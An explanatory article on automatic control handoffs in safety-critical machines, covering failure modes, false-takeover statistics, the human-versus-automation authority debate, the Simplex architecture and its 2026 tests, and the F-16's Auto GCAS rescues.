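# Automatic control handoffs when a system fails, and the risk that automation overrides people in a crisis

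## How a control handoff works and where it can fail

A control handoff is the transfer of control over a machine or process from one controller, human or computer, to another. Engineers build automatic handoffs into aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and other systems in which a loss of control can quickly become fatal. For example, a backup computer may replace one that has failed, a car may brake when its driver does not, or an autopilot may disconnect and leave the pilots to fly. These handoffs can save people who are unconscious or too slow to act, but they can also take control from people who were handling the situation correctly, such as when a sensor is faulty. Engineers and regulators therefore still disagree about whether the person or the machine should prevail when their commands conflict in an emergency.

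### The parts of a handoff

Automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car has all the parts of a control handoff. The driver is the primary system, meaning the controller normally in charge. A radar or camera and its computer form the monitor, which detects whether the controller in charge is failing or the car is about to cross a safety limit. The backup is the computer that applies the brakes. The switching logic is the rule that sets when control passes to the backup and when it passes back, for instance once the car has stopped. A handoff in which a machine takes control without a request from the operator, as it does here, is called a takeover.

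Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) worked through the probabilities for this case in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*. Their computer first classifies the traffic as safe or unsafe (for example, unsafe if the car in front suddenly slows). It checks whether the driver is already braking only if it has classified the traffic as unsafe. If the driver is not braking, the computer brakes.

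Both checks can go wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that the car brakes when it should is the chance that it recognises the danger multiplied by the chance that it recognises that the driver has done nothing. With illustrative values of 95% and 99%, that gives about 94%. If the system only sounds a warning, the driver must also respond, and if the chance of that is 80%, the combined chance falls to about 75%. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude from this that automatic action always prevents at least as many accidents as a warning based on the same sensors.

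### Who hands over to whom

Control can pass from one machine to another. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives the example of a reserve ventilation fan that starts when the main one stops and does the same job. ONR contrasts this with a true safety system, which it compares to the net under a tightrope walker, who could keep walking without it. Many backups resemble the net in that they do less than the primary system but do it more reliably. The Simplex design, which pairs a complex controller with a simple one, is based on this idea.

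Control can also pass from human to machine, as in the braking car. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, mention two common triggers. The operator may be about to break a constraint, such as an aircraft's safe flight limits, or the link to a remote operator may have failed.

In the remaining direction, from machine to human, it matters a great deal who starts the transfer. Inagaki (2018), in *権限共有と権限委譲* (roughly, "sharing and trading of authority"), describes a driver using adaptive cruise control, which automatically keeps a distance from the car ahead. The driver notices that someone in the next lane wants to cut in, switches the system off to make room, and then switches it back on. Both transfers are easy because the driver chose when to make them and knew what was going on.

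An emergency handoff to a person is much harder. Curry and Gai (1976), as summarised in a MITRE review of failure-detection research, split the response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. A person who has not been flying or driving has to do all three from scratch. In 1994 the autopilot of an ATR-72 airliner near Chicago was countering a tendency to turn right as ice built up on the wings. The crew could see the ice but did not know what the autopilot was doing about it. Sheridan and Nadler (2006) recount in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* that the autopilot reached its limit and disengaged, as its designers intended. The aircraft rolled sharply to the right, and the surprised crew could not recover it.

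Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions as the "classic" approach to automation, and argued that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, raised similar concerns in a talk covered by Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026). She said that people are poor at monitoring for rare failures and that most autonomous systems cannot recognise their own limits and call for help.

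### Four failures

**A handoff may not happen in a real emergency.** In the braking car, this happens whenever either check misses the emergency. It can also happen when control leaves one controller without passing to another. In 1972, the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 over the Florida Everglades was busy with a faulty landing-gear light when someone accidentally switched off the autopilot's altitude hold. Nobody noticed, and the aircraft slowly descended until it crashed into the swamp. Sheridan and Nadler put much of the blame on the automation's feedback to the crew, which was too weak for such an important change.

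If the computer takes control when there is no real danger, the car brakes hard on a clear road and the vehicle behind may run into it. Checking whether the driver is braking does little to prevent this. A driver on a clear road has no reason to brake, so the computer correctly registers "no braking" and goes ahead. Preventing the error therefore depends almost entirely on the computer reading the traffic correctly.

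A common-cause failure occurs when one fault disables or misleads both the primary system and its backup. Suppose each of two computers fails in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But if one failure in a hundred comes from something the computers share, such as a power supply or a software error, both fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often. Adding a third computer with the same power supply and software would not help much. The remedy is to separate what the controllers depend on. Airliners carry standby instruments for this reason, and these use different sensors and power sources from the flight computers, according to an undated FlightGlobal editorial.

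People can also come to depend on a machine that is meant only to back them up. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report, discusses two airliners, at Detroit and Dallas, whose crews apparently did not check the aircraft's configuration before take-off. The automatic warning meant to catch that omission failed both times. Billings suggests that after years of reliable warnings, pilots may have begun to use the device as their first line of defence instead of their second. If so, the flights had only one effective safeguard against this error instead of the intended two.

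**Two controllers acting against each other.** An override is an action by which one controller defeats the commands of another, and trouble starts when both can do it. Tessier and Dehais give this a precise form by grading an agent's control over a resource, such as the brakes or the elevator of an aircraft:

- with *access*, the agent can use the resource, but has to wait until the other releases it;
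- with *pre-emptability*, the agent can take the resource while the other is using it;
- with a *control guarantee*, the agent can keep the resource, and the other cannot take it back.

If both agents have only access, they have to cooperate. If both have pre-emptability, each can keep taking control from the other indefinitely, which Tessier and Dehais call a possibly dangerous competition. If one has a control guarantee, the other cannot take control from it, even when it is wrong.

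An Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994 after the pilots kept trying to land while the autopilot, in the mode for abandoning a landing, kept commanding a climb. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents involved a similar conflict, in which automation repeatedly reversed the pilots' inputs. Tessier and Dehais cite flight-simulator experiments in which operators who ran into a conflict with the automation focused almost entirely on resolving it and missed visual and audible alarms. This makes the person best placed to spot the error less likely to notice the evidence for it.

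### Why rare emergencies produce false takeovers

Designers can make the monitor more sensitive so that it misses fewer emergencies, but it will then trigger more often when nothing is wrong. This is a bad tradeoff for rare dangers, as a hypothetical but not extreme case shows.

Suppose a real danger arises once in 100,000 hours of operation. The monitor detects it 99% of the time and triggers falsely once in 10,000 hours. Over a million hours there will be 10 real dangers, of which the monitor catches 9.9 on average, and 100 false triggers. The share of takeovers that answer a real danger is therefore

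9.9 / (9.9 + 100) ≈ 0.09, or about 9%.

This monitor is acceptable by everyday standards. Someone who drives 300 hours a year would experience a false trigger about once every 33 years, though a million such drivers would together experience about 30,000 a year.

Better detection would barely raise the share of triggers that are real. With a monitor that never missed a failure, the share would be 10 out of 110, still about 9%. Cutting false triggers to a tenth would raise it to about half. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out that because collisions are so rare, only a small proportion of collision alarms in cars will be true, even with a sensitive detector and a low false-alarm rate. Intuition is a bad guide here. Sheridan and Nadler note that people often neglect base rates and tend to treat very small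 numbers, such as one in 100,000 and one in 100 million, as much the same.

A low share of true alarms does not settle whether the machine should act, since the two kinds of mistake can differ enormously in cost. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, given that the monitor has triggered. To minimise the expected loss, the machine should take over if

p × (loss from not acting) > (1 − p) × (loss from acting wrongly).

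With p at 9%, a takeover is worthwhile when the loss from not acting is more than about ten times the loss from acting wrongly. A collision at speed is usually far more than ten times as bad as needless braking, so the car should brake even though it will be wrong ten times out of eleven. For an aircraft close to the ground, a mistaken manoeuvre can kill everyone on board, so the two losses are about equal and p has to exceed one half.

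The loss from not acting is the difficult term to estimate because it depends on what the person would have done. If an alert driver would have avoided nine out of ten of these collisions, the expected loss from leaving the driver in control falls to a tenth, and a takeover that looked justified may no longer be. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) accounts for this by including the rates of misses and false alarms for both the human and the automation, along with the costs and benefits and the prior probability of failure. Designers rarely know the human rates well for very rare events, so the rule is probably more useful for exposing assumptions than for producing an exact threshold.

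Inagaki and Sheridan observe that a computer can make false takeovers less likely by postponing its judgement to the last possible moment, which lets it collect more evidence. Automatic brakes can wait that long, but a warning has to come earlier because the driver needs time to react to it. The drawback of waiting is that a last-moment takeover leaves a person almost no time to cancel it if it is wrong.

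### Two positions on final authority

Whoever has final authority prevails when human and machine disagree. One position is that the operator must always be able to prevail. The first principle of Billings's "human-centered automation" is that the human operator must be in command, which he derived from the operator's responsibility. American aviation rules hold the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and grant essentially unlimited authority to match. Pilots can command only if they are informed and involved, so on this view the automation must be predictable and pilots must be able to monitor it. Because people fail too, Billings also wanted the automation to monitor the pilot.

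His other, practical argument was that aircraft break in ways no designer foresaw, and people can reason about new situations, which the computers of 1991 could do only in narrow, well-understood domains. Pritchett argues that a person can delegate authority to a machine and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for the outcome. The FlightGlobal editorial states the principle as "The captain is still the captain". Pritchett adds that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights and that pilots usually deal with them quietly. Those successes never appear in accident statistics.

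The opposing position is that the machine must override people when they are too slow, impaired or mistaken. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that such takeovers may be indispensable for safety. They add that if an emergency left no time for a human decision, it may be unwise to blame the operator merely for having held all the authority. They also compare two ways to protect a driver who starts to change lanes into the path of a faster car. "Hard" protection temporarily ignores the driver's steering, while "soft" protection only stiffens the wheel, so a determined driver can still change lanes. Hard protection prevents the most collisions, but it also blocks a safe lane change whenever the computer misreads the traffic.

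In simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, in which the computer never made a mistake, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. They suggest soft protection as one compromise, though it would allow some collisions that hard protection would have prevented.

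British nuclear regulation is stricter. Under ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems*, safety systems should start automatically for faults that develop quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes, and should then need no human intervention. Operators may start safety functions themselves, but they "cannot negate a correct safety system action". However, an operator who wants to stop an automatic action usually believes that it is not correct. A design that physically prevents operators from stopping correct actions will also prevent them from stopping mistaken ones, unless it can distinguish between them.

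## The Simplex architecture: a simple backup for a complex controller

It is easier to tell whether a backup is acting correctly when both controllers are computers and engineers can prove in advance what one of them will do. The Simplex architecture uses this arrangement. Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex, high-performance controller that nobody has verified runs the machine until a monitor detects that this is no longer safe. A much simpler backup, whose behaviour engineers have verified, then takes over.

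A common alternative was to have several teams write the same program in different ways, hoping they would not all make the same mistake. Sha questioned whether this diversity makes software robust, partly because it divides resources. With a fixed budget and three versions, each version gets only a third of the effort. Simplex needs only one trustworthy version, which can be basic. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the design as a way to combine two algorithms, keeping the safety of one and gaining the features of the other.

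A University of Illinois lecture illustrates the idea with a student called Joe, who has to write a sorting program. He remembers bubble sort, which is slow, and has a 50% chance of correctly writing quicksort, which is fast. A correct fast program earns an A, a correct slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F. Joe can write a program that runs quicksort first, checks the result, and runs bubble sort if the check fails. He then gets an A half the time and a B otherwise.

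This works for Joe because a botched sort does no harm and he still has the original list. A car heading for a wall cannot return to where it was a second ago, so its backup has to carry on from whatever state the primary has left the car in. Engineers call this forward recovery. According to slides from a Purdue University reading group, software designers seldom used it because it seemed too difficult, but Sha found that they could use it systematically for control systems that piecewise linear equations describe well enough.

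The same slides give the Boeing 777 as an example. Its flight controls run on three parallel channels, each with three different makes of processor. Because an error in shared software could still affect every channel, the aircraft also has two different control programs, a sophisticated new one and an older one based on the 747's. Auto GCAS, which is in service on fighter jets, is similar to Simplex but has a person as the primary controller. It takes control when the pilot does not respond.

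### The recoverable region

The backup can only help if it gets control while the system is still in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. A state consists of all the quantities that determine what happens next, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. Being in the recoverable region is a stricter condition than being safe right now. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s one metre from a wall has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time.

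For a simple backup, engineers can calculate such a region in advance. Let x be the list of deviations from the target state, and suppose that under the backup the system obeys dx/dt = Ax, where A is stable, meaning that all deviations eventually die away. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, review the standard method. It starts by solving

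A′P + PA = −Q

for the matrix P, where the prime denotes a transpose and Q is a positive-definite matrix such as the identity. The quantity V = x′Px then behaves like energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls for as long as the backup is in control. A system that starts with

x′Px ≤ c

will therefore never leave that set under the backup. With two quantities the set is an ellipse, and c determines its size. The designer picks the largest c for which the whole ellipse lies within the safety limits and the backup never needs more force than the machine can supply.

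For example, suppose a robot has to stay within 1 m of its path. It is y metres to the left of the path and moving left at speed w, and the backup gives it a leftward acceleration of −y − w. With Q as the identity, the equation gives V = 1.5y² + yw + w², and the largest ellipse that fits within the 1 m limit is V ≤ 1.25.

Now suppose the robot is exactly on its path but drifting left at 1.5 m/s. Here V is 2.25, well outside the ellipse, so the monitor would already have given control to the backup. But solving the equation of motion shows that if the backup took over only at this point, the robot would drift no further than 0.82 m. The ellipse is over-cautious, because many states outside it are recoverable, as well as every state inside it. The resulting false takeovers don't endanger the robot, but if they happen often enough, there is little point in having the complex controller.

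The monitor also has to act one control step before the state would leave the region. It checks the state at intervals, and the primary's last command stays in force between checks. If the monitor waited until x′Px exceeded c, the robot would already be outside the region the proof covers. So the monitor predicts the state that the primary's proposed command would produce at the next step, and blocks the command if that state is outside the region. The current state is still inside, so the backup's guarantee holds when it takes over. Safety then follows by induction, because the system starts inside the region and, at every step, either the primary's command or the backup keeps it there.

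This argument doesn't cover how long recovery takes. Adhikary and Dey (2026) point out in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing backups ignore real-time deadlines for correcting a dangerous course. Their own method makes the deadline part of the design problem, along with enlarging the region in which the system can safely operate.

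### A braking example

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup brakes at 6 m/s², and checking and actuation together take 0.3 s. Since stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes v²/2a metres, control must pass to the backup at a distance of at least

0.3 × 20 + 20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 6 + 33.3 = 39.3 m.

If the monitor triggers at 40 m, the car stops in time, but 39 m is slightly too late. This assumes that the car holds its speed during the 0.3 s, but a faulty primary might be accelerating it. At 3 m/s², the car would need about 42.5 m to stop, so a careful designer would calculate the trigger distance for the worst command the primary could give.

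Now suppose that both controllers rely on the same range sensor, and it reads 10 m too long. The monitor triggers at a reading of 39.3 m, when the obstacle is really 29.3 m away. The car travels 6 m before the brakes act, which leaves 23.3 m, and it hits the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 6 × 23.3) ≈ 11 m/s,

or about 40 km/h. The monitor, the switching logic and the brakes all worked as specified. The mathematics of the proof is still correct as well, but it assumed that the measured distance was the true distance.

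This is a common-cause failure, since the same wrong reading keeps the monitor from triggering and the primary from braking. A separate sensor for the monitor would help a lot. If only the primary's sensor overestimated the distance, the monitor would trigger in time, and if only the monitor's did, a working primary would brake by itself. But the extra sensor can also underestimate the distance, and a 10 m error would then make the monitor trigger at 49.3 m, which may be a false takeover.

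The other assumptions matter about as much. On a wet road where the car can only brake at 4 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s even with a perfect sensor. If checking and actuation take 0.5 s instead of 0.3 s, the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. An obstacle moving towards the car at 5 m/s would cover about 18 m in the time the car needs to stop.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, states such assumptions explicitly. Its guarantee for a self-driving car holds only if no sensor fails, the brakes work, and obstacles are stationary or moving away. The safety layer finds obstacles with lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses, and detection is certain only if an obstacle is tall enough for its distance. This limits the car's safe speed. In the braking example, if detection were certain only within 30 m, the car would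 have to stay below about 17 m/s.

Crenshaw dealt with unreliable sensing on a laboratory testbed at Illinois, where a camera system located nine cars that sometimes collided. In trials, her Simplex version of the vision software reported cars correctly at least 99% of the time. It also attached a confidence level to each location so that other software could stop a car whose position was too uncertain. This is a sensible precaution against noisy or missing data, but it would not have helped with the range sensor above unless something had revealed that the reading was wrong.

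### Returning control, and safety filters

The switching logic also has to determine when the primary gets control back. If that happened as soon as the state was inside the region again, a faulty primary could push the state straight back out, and control might change hands many times a second. This rapid switching, called chattering, can wear out the actuators and make the system unstable, even if each controller would keep it stable by itself.

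One remedy is to keep the backup in charge for a minimum time. Another, called hysteresis, is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. Jäger and colleagues return control only when V ≤ αc, with α between 0 and 1. In the drifting robot example, with α = 0.8, the backup would take over before V exceeded 1.25 and keep control until V fell to 1.

Neither remedy checks whether the fault has gone away. Suppose the backup has stopped a car in front of an obstacle that the primary failed to detect. The car is now stationary and well inside the recoverable region, so the primary gets control back and drives forward until the backup brakes again. The car could repeat this indefinitely without crashing or making progress. If a fault is likely to persist, it is probably better to leave the backup in control until someone has found the cause.

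Safety filters avoid the handoff altogether. The primary stays in charge, but the filter changes its command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. In a common form, the filter chooses the command u that minimises

‖u − u_primary‖²

subject to the system remaining in the safe set. If the primary steers slightly too far to the left, a filter reduces the steering angle, whereas Simplex would replace the whole controller. This makes a filter much less disruptive when the primary is nearly right.

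Jäger and colleagues give several reasons for preferring Simplex anyway. A filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle, and for some systems it is hard to guarantee that the computer will finish in time. The problem may also have no solution if the constraints conflict. Filters can chatter too, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set turn the constraint on and off.

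Designers can also blend the two controllers by averaging their commands, with more weight on the backup as danger approaches. This makes the transition smoother, but the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. For example, if the primary steers left around a tree and the backup steers right, an equal blend sends the vehicle straight into the tree.

### Tests from 2026

Learned controllers, which have already flown the X-62A fighter, are natural candidates for the primary controller in a Simplex design because they can perform very well but are very hard to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, such as large language models. The paper is a research agenda without test results, but other groups have tested more specific extensions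 of Simplex.

Perception Simplex stops the car when its lidar detector finds a dangerous obstacle that the learned perception system has missed. The detector has no information about lanes, so the car also stops for obstacles that are only near its path. A later design by Bansal and colleagues lets the safety layer use lane positions from the learned system. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle without braking for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

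Safety standards normally keep unverified outputs like these out of the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues argue that the safety layer can use such an output if it is independent of the function that the layer protects, which here is obstacle detection. They rule out using anything that the learned obstacle detector depends on, because a single fault could then disable both detectors.

They tested the design in CARLA, a driving simulator, with ten runs per condition. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the learned system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unprotected car hit it every time, while both the old and the new Simplex designs always stopped. When it was in the next lane, no car hit anything, but the old design completed only 10% of the routes and the new one 70%. The unprotected car completed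 all of them, in about 10.5 s instead of 15.1 s.

The safety layer can also send the location of a missed obstacle back to the planner, which may then find a way around it before emergency braking is needed. The driving model in the CARLA tests could not accept this information, so Bansal and colleagues tested this part in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed the route in 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both parts together in one vehicle, and none of these results come from a real car.

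The independence assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Lane detection and obstacle detection use the same sensors, so glare or dirt could degrade both at once. If the learned system missed an obstacle and misplaced the lane boundary, the new design might only release the throttle where the old one would have braked.

Bansal and colleagues accept some extra risk in this case. If every fault had a 50% chance of spreading along each link, then by their formulas the chance of a system failure after a double fault would be 50% for the old design, 62.5% for the new one and 75% with no safety layer. They justify this by pointing out that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway because it may drift into other traffic, but the old design would at least have stopped for the obstacle.

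Jäger and colleagues reduced over-caution by giving a delivery robot two backups. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers sooner. The primary controller can stay in control as long as at least one backup could recover from the predicted state. The monitor also estimates how sharply the path ahead bends, so the region of recoverable states only has to be valid for the upcoming bends rather than every possible one.

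The first tests used an idealised simulation with the same equations as the safety analysis. In each of 1,000 runs per set-up, the primary's steering was reversed for three seconds. Looking one control step (0.05 s) ahead was enough to keep the robot within its 1 m limit in every run. Having both backups available gave a fairly small gain, as the primary kept control until the robot was on average 0.44 m off its path, compared with 0.39 m when only the faster backup was available.

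They then moved to the Gazebo simulator, where they modelled wheel slip and sensor noise, and to a physical robot. The table shows the largest distance from a circular path in any set-up.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Gazebo simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

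The one-step check was sufficient in theory, but it let the real robot get more than 11 m off its path. The equations had left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Looking 15 steps ahead fixed the problem, but Jäger and colleagues found that number by experiment, so there is no proof that it would be enough on a different surface or at a higher speed. At 10 steps, only the set-up with both backups exceeded the limit on the real robot, even though it had restricted the primary controller least in the idealised simulation.

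Finally, they had a neural network, trained on data from manual driving, control the real robot on an urban test track. The monitor looked 12 steps ahead. Over three runs, a backup took over about once per run for at most 1.05 s, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. This is encouraging, but three runs provide little evidence about rare failures.

**Checking whether the mission is still feasible.** A vehicle can drive safely and still fail at its task, for example by skipping a required checkpoint or taking a route that uses up its fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer finish its mission. A fallback controller then takes over, slowing the car and keeping it in its lane.

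They tested this in highway-env, another driving simulator, with 108 runs per method and deliberately faulty commands from the planner. With a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety, the vehicle completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor, and the monitor detected none of the mission faults. With the new monitor, the vehicle completed 73%. In a smaller simulated test of 36 runs per method, where a learned controller chose the commands, the new monitor raised the completion rate from 28% to 75%.

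Here too, predicting four steps ahead instead of one improved the monitor's results, raising the share of missions completed from 52% to 72% and cutting fallback takeovers from about 17 per run to about five. In runs without injected faults, the monitor wrongly rejected 1% to 11% of feasible commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted.

In all 30 unsuccessful runs, the fallback had taken over but could not save the mission, and in 24 of them the car also violated a driving-safety limit. Most of these were not detection failures. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the system needs a stronger fallback and the ability to replan the mission. In Sha's terms, they had a monitor and a simple backup but had not established which states the backup could recover from.

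## Auto GCAS: taking control from a fighter pilot who does not respond

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground and flies it into a climb. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed it over nearly three decades, and it entered service on the F-16 in 2014. The recovery is a single simple manoeuvre. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) notes that the system uses no machine learning.

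Auto GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. These accidents account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The pilot may have fainted in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated too long on a target.

According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the technology worked by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of an analysis of past accidents. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that this analysis had left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. When he added them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure.

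### From prediction to pull-up

Auto GCAS gets the aircraft's position from GPS and looks up the surrounding ground in an onboard digital terrain database. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares this path with the terrain. Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the recovery starts the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot rolls the aircraft abruptly upright, pulls up at about 5 g (five times normal gravity) until the aircraft is sure to clear the ground, and then returns control to the pilot.

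Auto GCAS simulates the backup's manoeuvre from the current state and checks whether it stays safe, whereas in the Simplex examples engineers worked out the recoverable region in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls the use of simulation an implicit approach. It copes better with changing surroundings, such as a new hill every few seconds. However, the prediction can become less accurate the further ahead the computer has to look, so a short, hard recovery is easier to predict than a long, gentle one.

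A harder pull also lets the system wait longer. If an aircraft with its wings level dives at angle γ and constant speed V, a pull-up at n g loses a height of

(V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)].

An aircraft diving at 45° and 250 m/s (about 490 knots) loses about 450 m of altitude if it pulls out to level flight at 5 g, but 1,640 m at 2 g. If it first has to roll upright, it loses roughly another 180 m for every second the roll takes.

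### Three requirements in order of priority

The developers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last has a large effect on when the system triggers.

**Do no harm.** The system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or endanger either. Hardware and software checks must therefore confirm that a recovery is safe before it starts. If the data are doubtful, the priority on avoiding harm favours doing nothing, since that leaves the pilot no worse off than in an aircraft without the system.

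The second requirement mainly affects timing. Fighter pilots deliberately fly low, dive at targets and manoeuvre hard close to the ground, so a system that triggered at a comfortable height would interrupt them constantly. Engineers call an unnecessary or early intervention a nuisance. To avoid one, according to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), the recovery must use the strongest command allowed, and its lowest point must just reach the edge of a predefined buffer above the ground. If the aircraft stays above the buffer, the recovery could have started later.

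Preventing collisions comes third, so the designers will accept some crashes if preventing them would mean causing others or repeatedly disrupting flights. This order also has a practical reason, since pilots may turn the system off if it makes mistakes, and it then can't prevent any collisions. Hobbs and Li cite a study of pilots' trust in the system in which one pilot said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

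### Why acting late reduces conflict

Close to the ground, a takeover is worthwhile only if the danger is more likely real than not. Auto GCAS meets this condition by waiting until the last moment at which recovery is possible. A pilot diving from high altitude may well be attacking a target and will pull up soon. By the last moment, this is much less likely, because a capable pilot would already have pulled up. Hobbs and Li write that the system acts only after a human pilot would have acted.

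Because Auto GCAS waits, it also does not need to check the pilot separately, whereas automatic brakes do check the driver. If the pilot responds to the warning by pulling up, the predicted path moves away from the ground and the trigger condition no longer holds.

A pilot who disagrees with a takeover can override it, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. In Tessier and Dehais's terms, the system can take the controls from the pilot but has no control guarantee. The override does not make the system less effective for an unconscious pilot, who cannot use it, and it gives a conscious pilot some protection against a false takeover.

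The difficult case is a pilot who is awake but mistaken. In June 2020 an F-22 pilot over Alaska became disoriented in cloud or poor visibility and banked to 135°, leaving the jet partly upside down with its nose falling. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft. But a disoriented pilot may feel certain that the aircraft is level, and so could cancel a correct recovery. Removing the override would prevent this mistake but leave pilots unable to stop the system when the terrain data are wrong.

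*Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks* (Atkins, 2009) proposes that the human should keep ultimate authority until there is a "grave risk", when automation should override the human only to restore a safe state. The machine estimates whether the risk is grave, so an error could lead it to take control when it shouldn't. This objection is much weaker when an unconscious pilot is heading for the ground, because the pilot is making no judgement to overrule and the likely alternative is a fatal crash. Billings's principle that the human must be in command also assumes that the human is able to command.

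The takeover is also very limited. Auto GCAS returns control after the recovery even if the pilot is still unconscious, and unlike Garmin Autoland, it cannot land the aircraft.

### The rescue of 5 May 2016

A student pilot with the call sign Ocho was practising air combat over Arizona while his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, flew a second F-16. Ocho rolled into a hard turn and fainted as the force of the turn drained blood from his brain. Pilots call this G-LOC, short for G-induced loss of consciousness. Ocho later said that his vision usually narrows first, but that he had no warning that day.

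The table shows the sequence as Hobbs and colleagues describe it. The fall from 17,000 to 8,000 feet took less than ten seconds.

| Altitude | Event |
|---|---|
| Above 17,000 ft | The student faints in a turn of nearly 9 g at over 400 knots |
| 12,500 ft | The instructor radios "two recover" ("two" is the student's aircraft) |
| Just above 11,000 ft | A cockpit warning calls "altitude, altitude" |
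| 11,000 ft | The instructor repeats his call more urgently |
| 9,000 ft | The instructor shouts the call again as Auto GCAS takes control |
| About 8,000 ft | The cockpit warning changes to "pull up" |

The jet descended at an average of more than 900 feet per second, a vertical speed of about 530 knots, so it must have been accelerating in a steep dive. Auto GCAS rolled it upright and pulled up at 5 g, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Shapiro gives the lowest altitude as under 4,400 feet, probably measured from sea level.

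Ocho woke to his instructor's voice, was confused for about a second, then saw the ground and pulled up. Auto GCAS had already started the recovery, and Lockheed Martin says his pull added to it.

At 900 feet per second, an aircraft covers 3,000 feet in a little over three seconds. Without Auto GCAS, the pilot would have had to begin an equally strong recovery, including rolling the aircraft upright, no more than about three seconds after the system did. He might conceivably have managed this, but it would have been extremely close. O'Sullivan was convinced that his student could not wake up in time.

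### How many pilots has it saved?

The most recent official count with a clear date appears to be from 2023, when Hobbs and Li at AFRL credited the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, one of which was presumably a two-seater. In an undated JNS report, *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary says the system has saved at least that many pilots and aircraft.

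Auto GCAS had saved four pilots by August 2016. By 2021 it had saved 11 pilots and 10 F-16s, according to Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*. Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s, based on incidents that the Air Force disclosed in 2022. The older figures are earlier totals from the same count, so they should not be added together.

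The number of F-22 saves is disputed. The Air Force Safety Center counts three, while Lockheed Martin, following an analysis by the Defense Department's safety office, counts only the one over Alaska. In one of the other two incidents, in 2016, Auto GCAS sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself. The Safety Center called it a save because without the alert he would probably have hit the water or gone below a 1,000-foot floor, though going below the floor would not necessarily have meant a crash.

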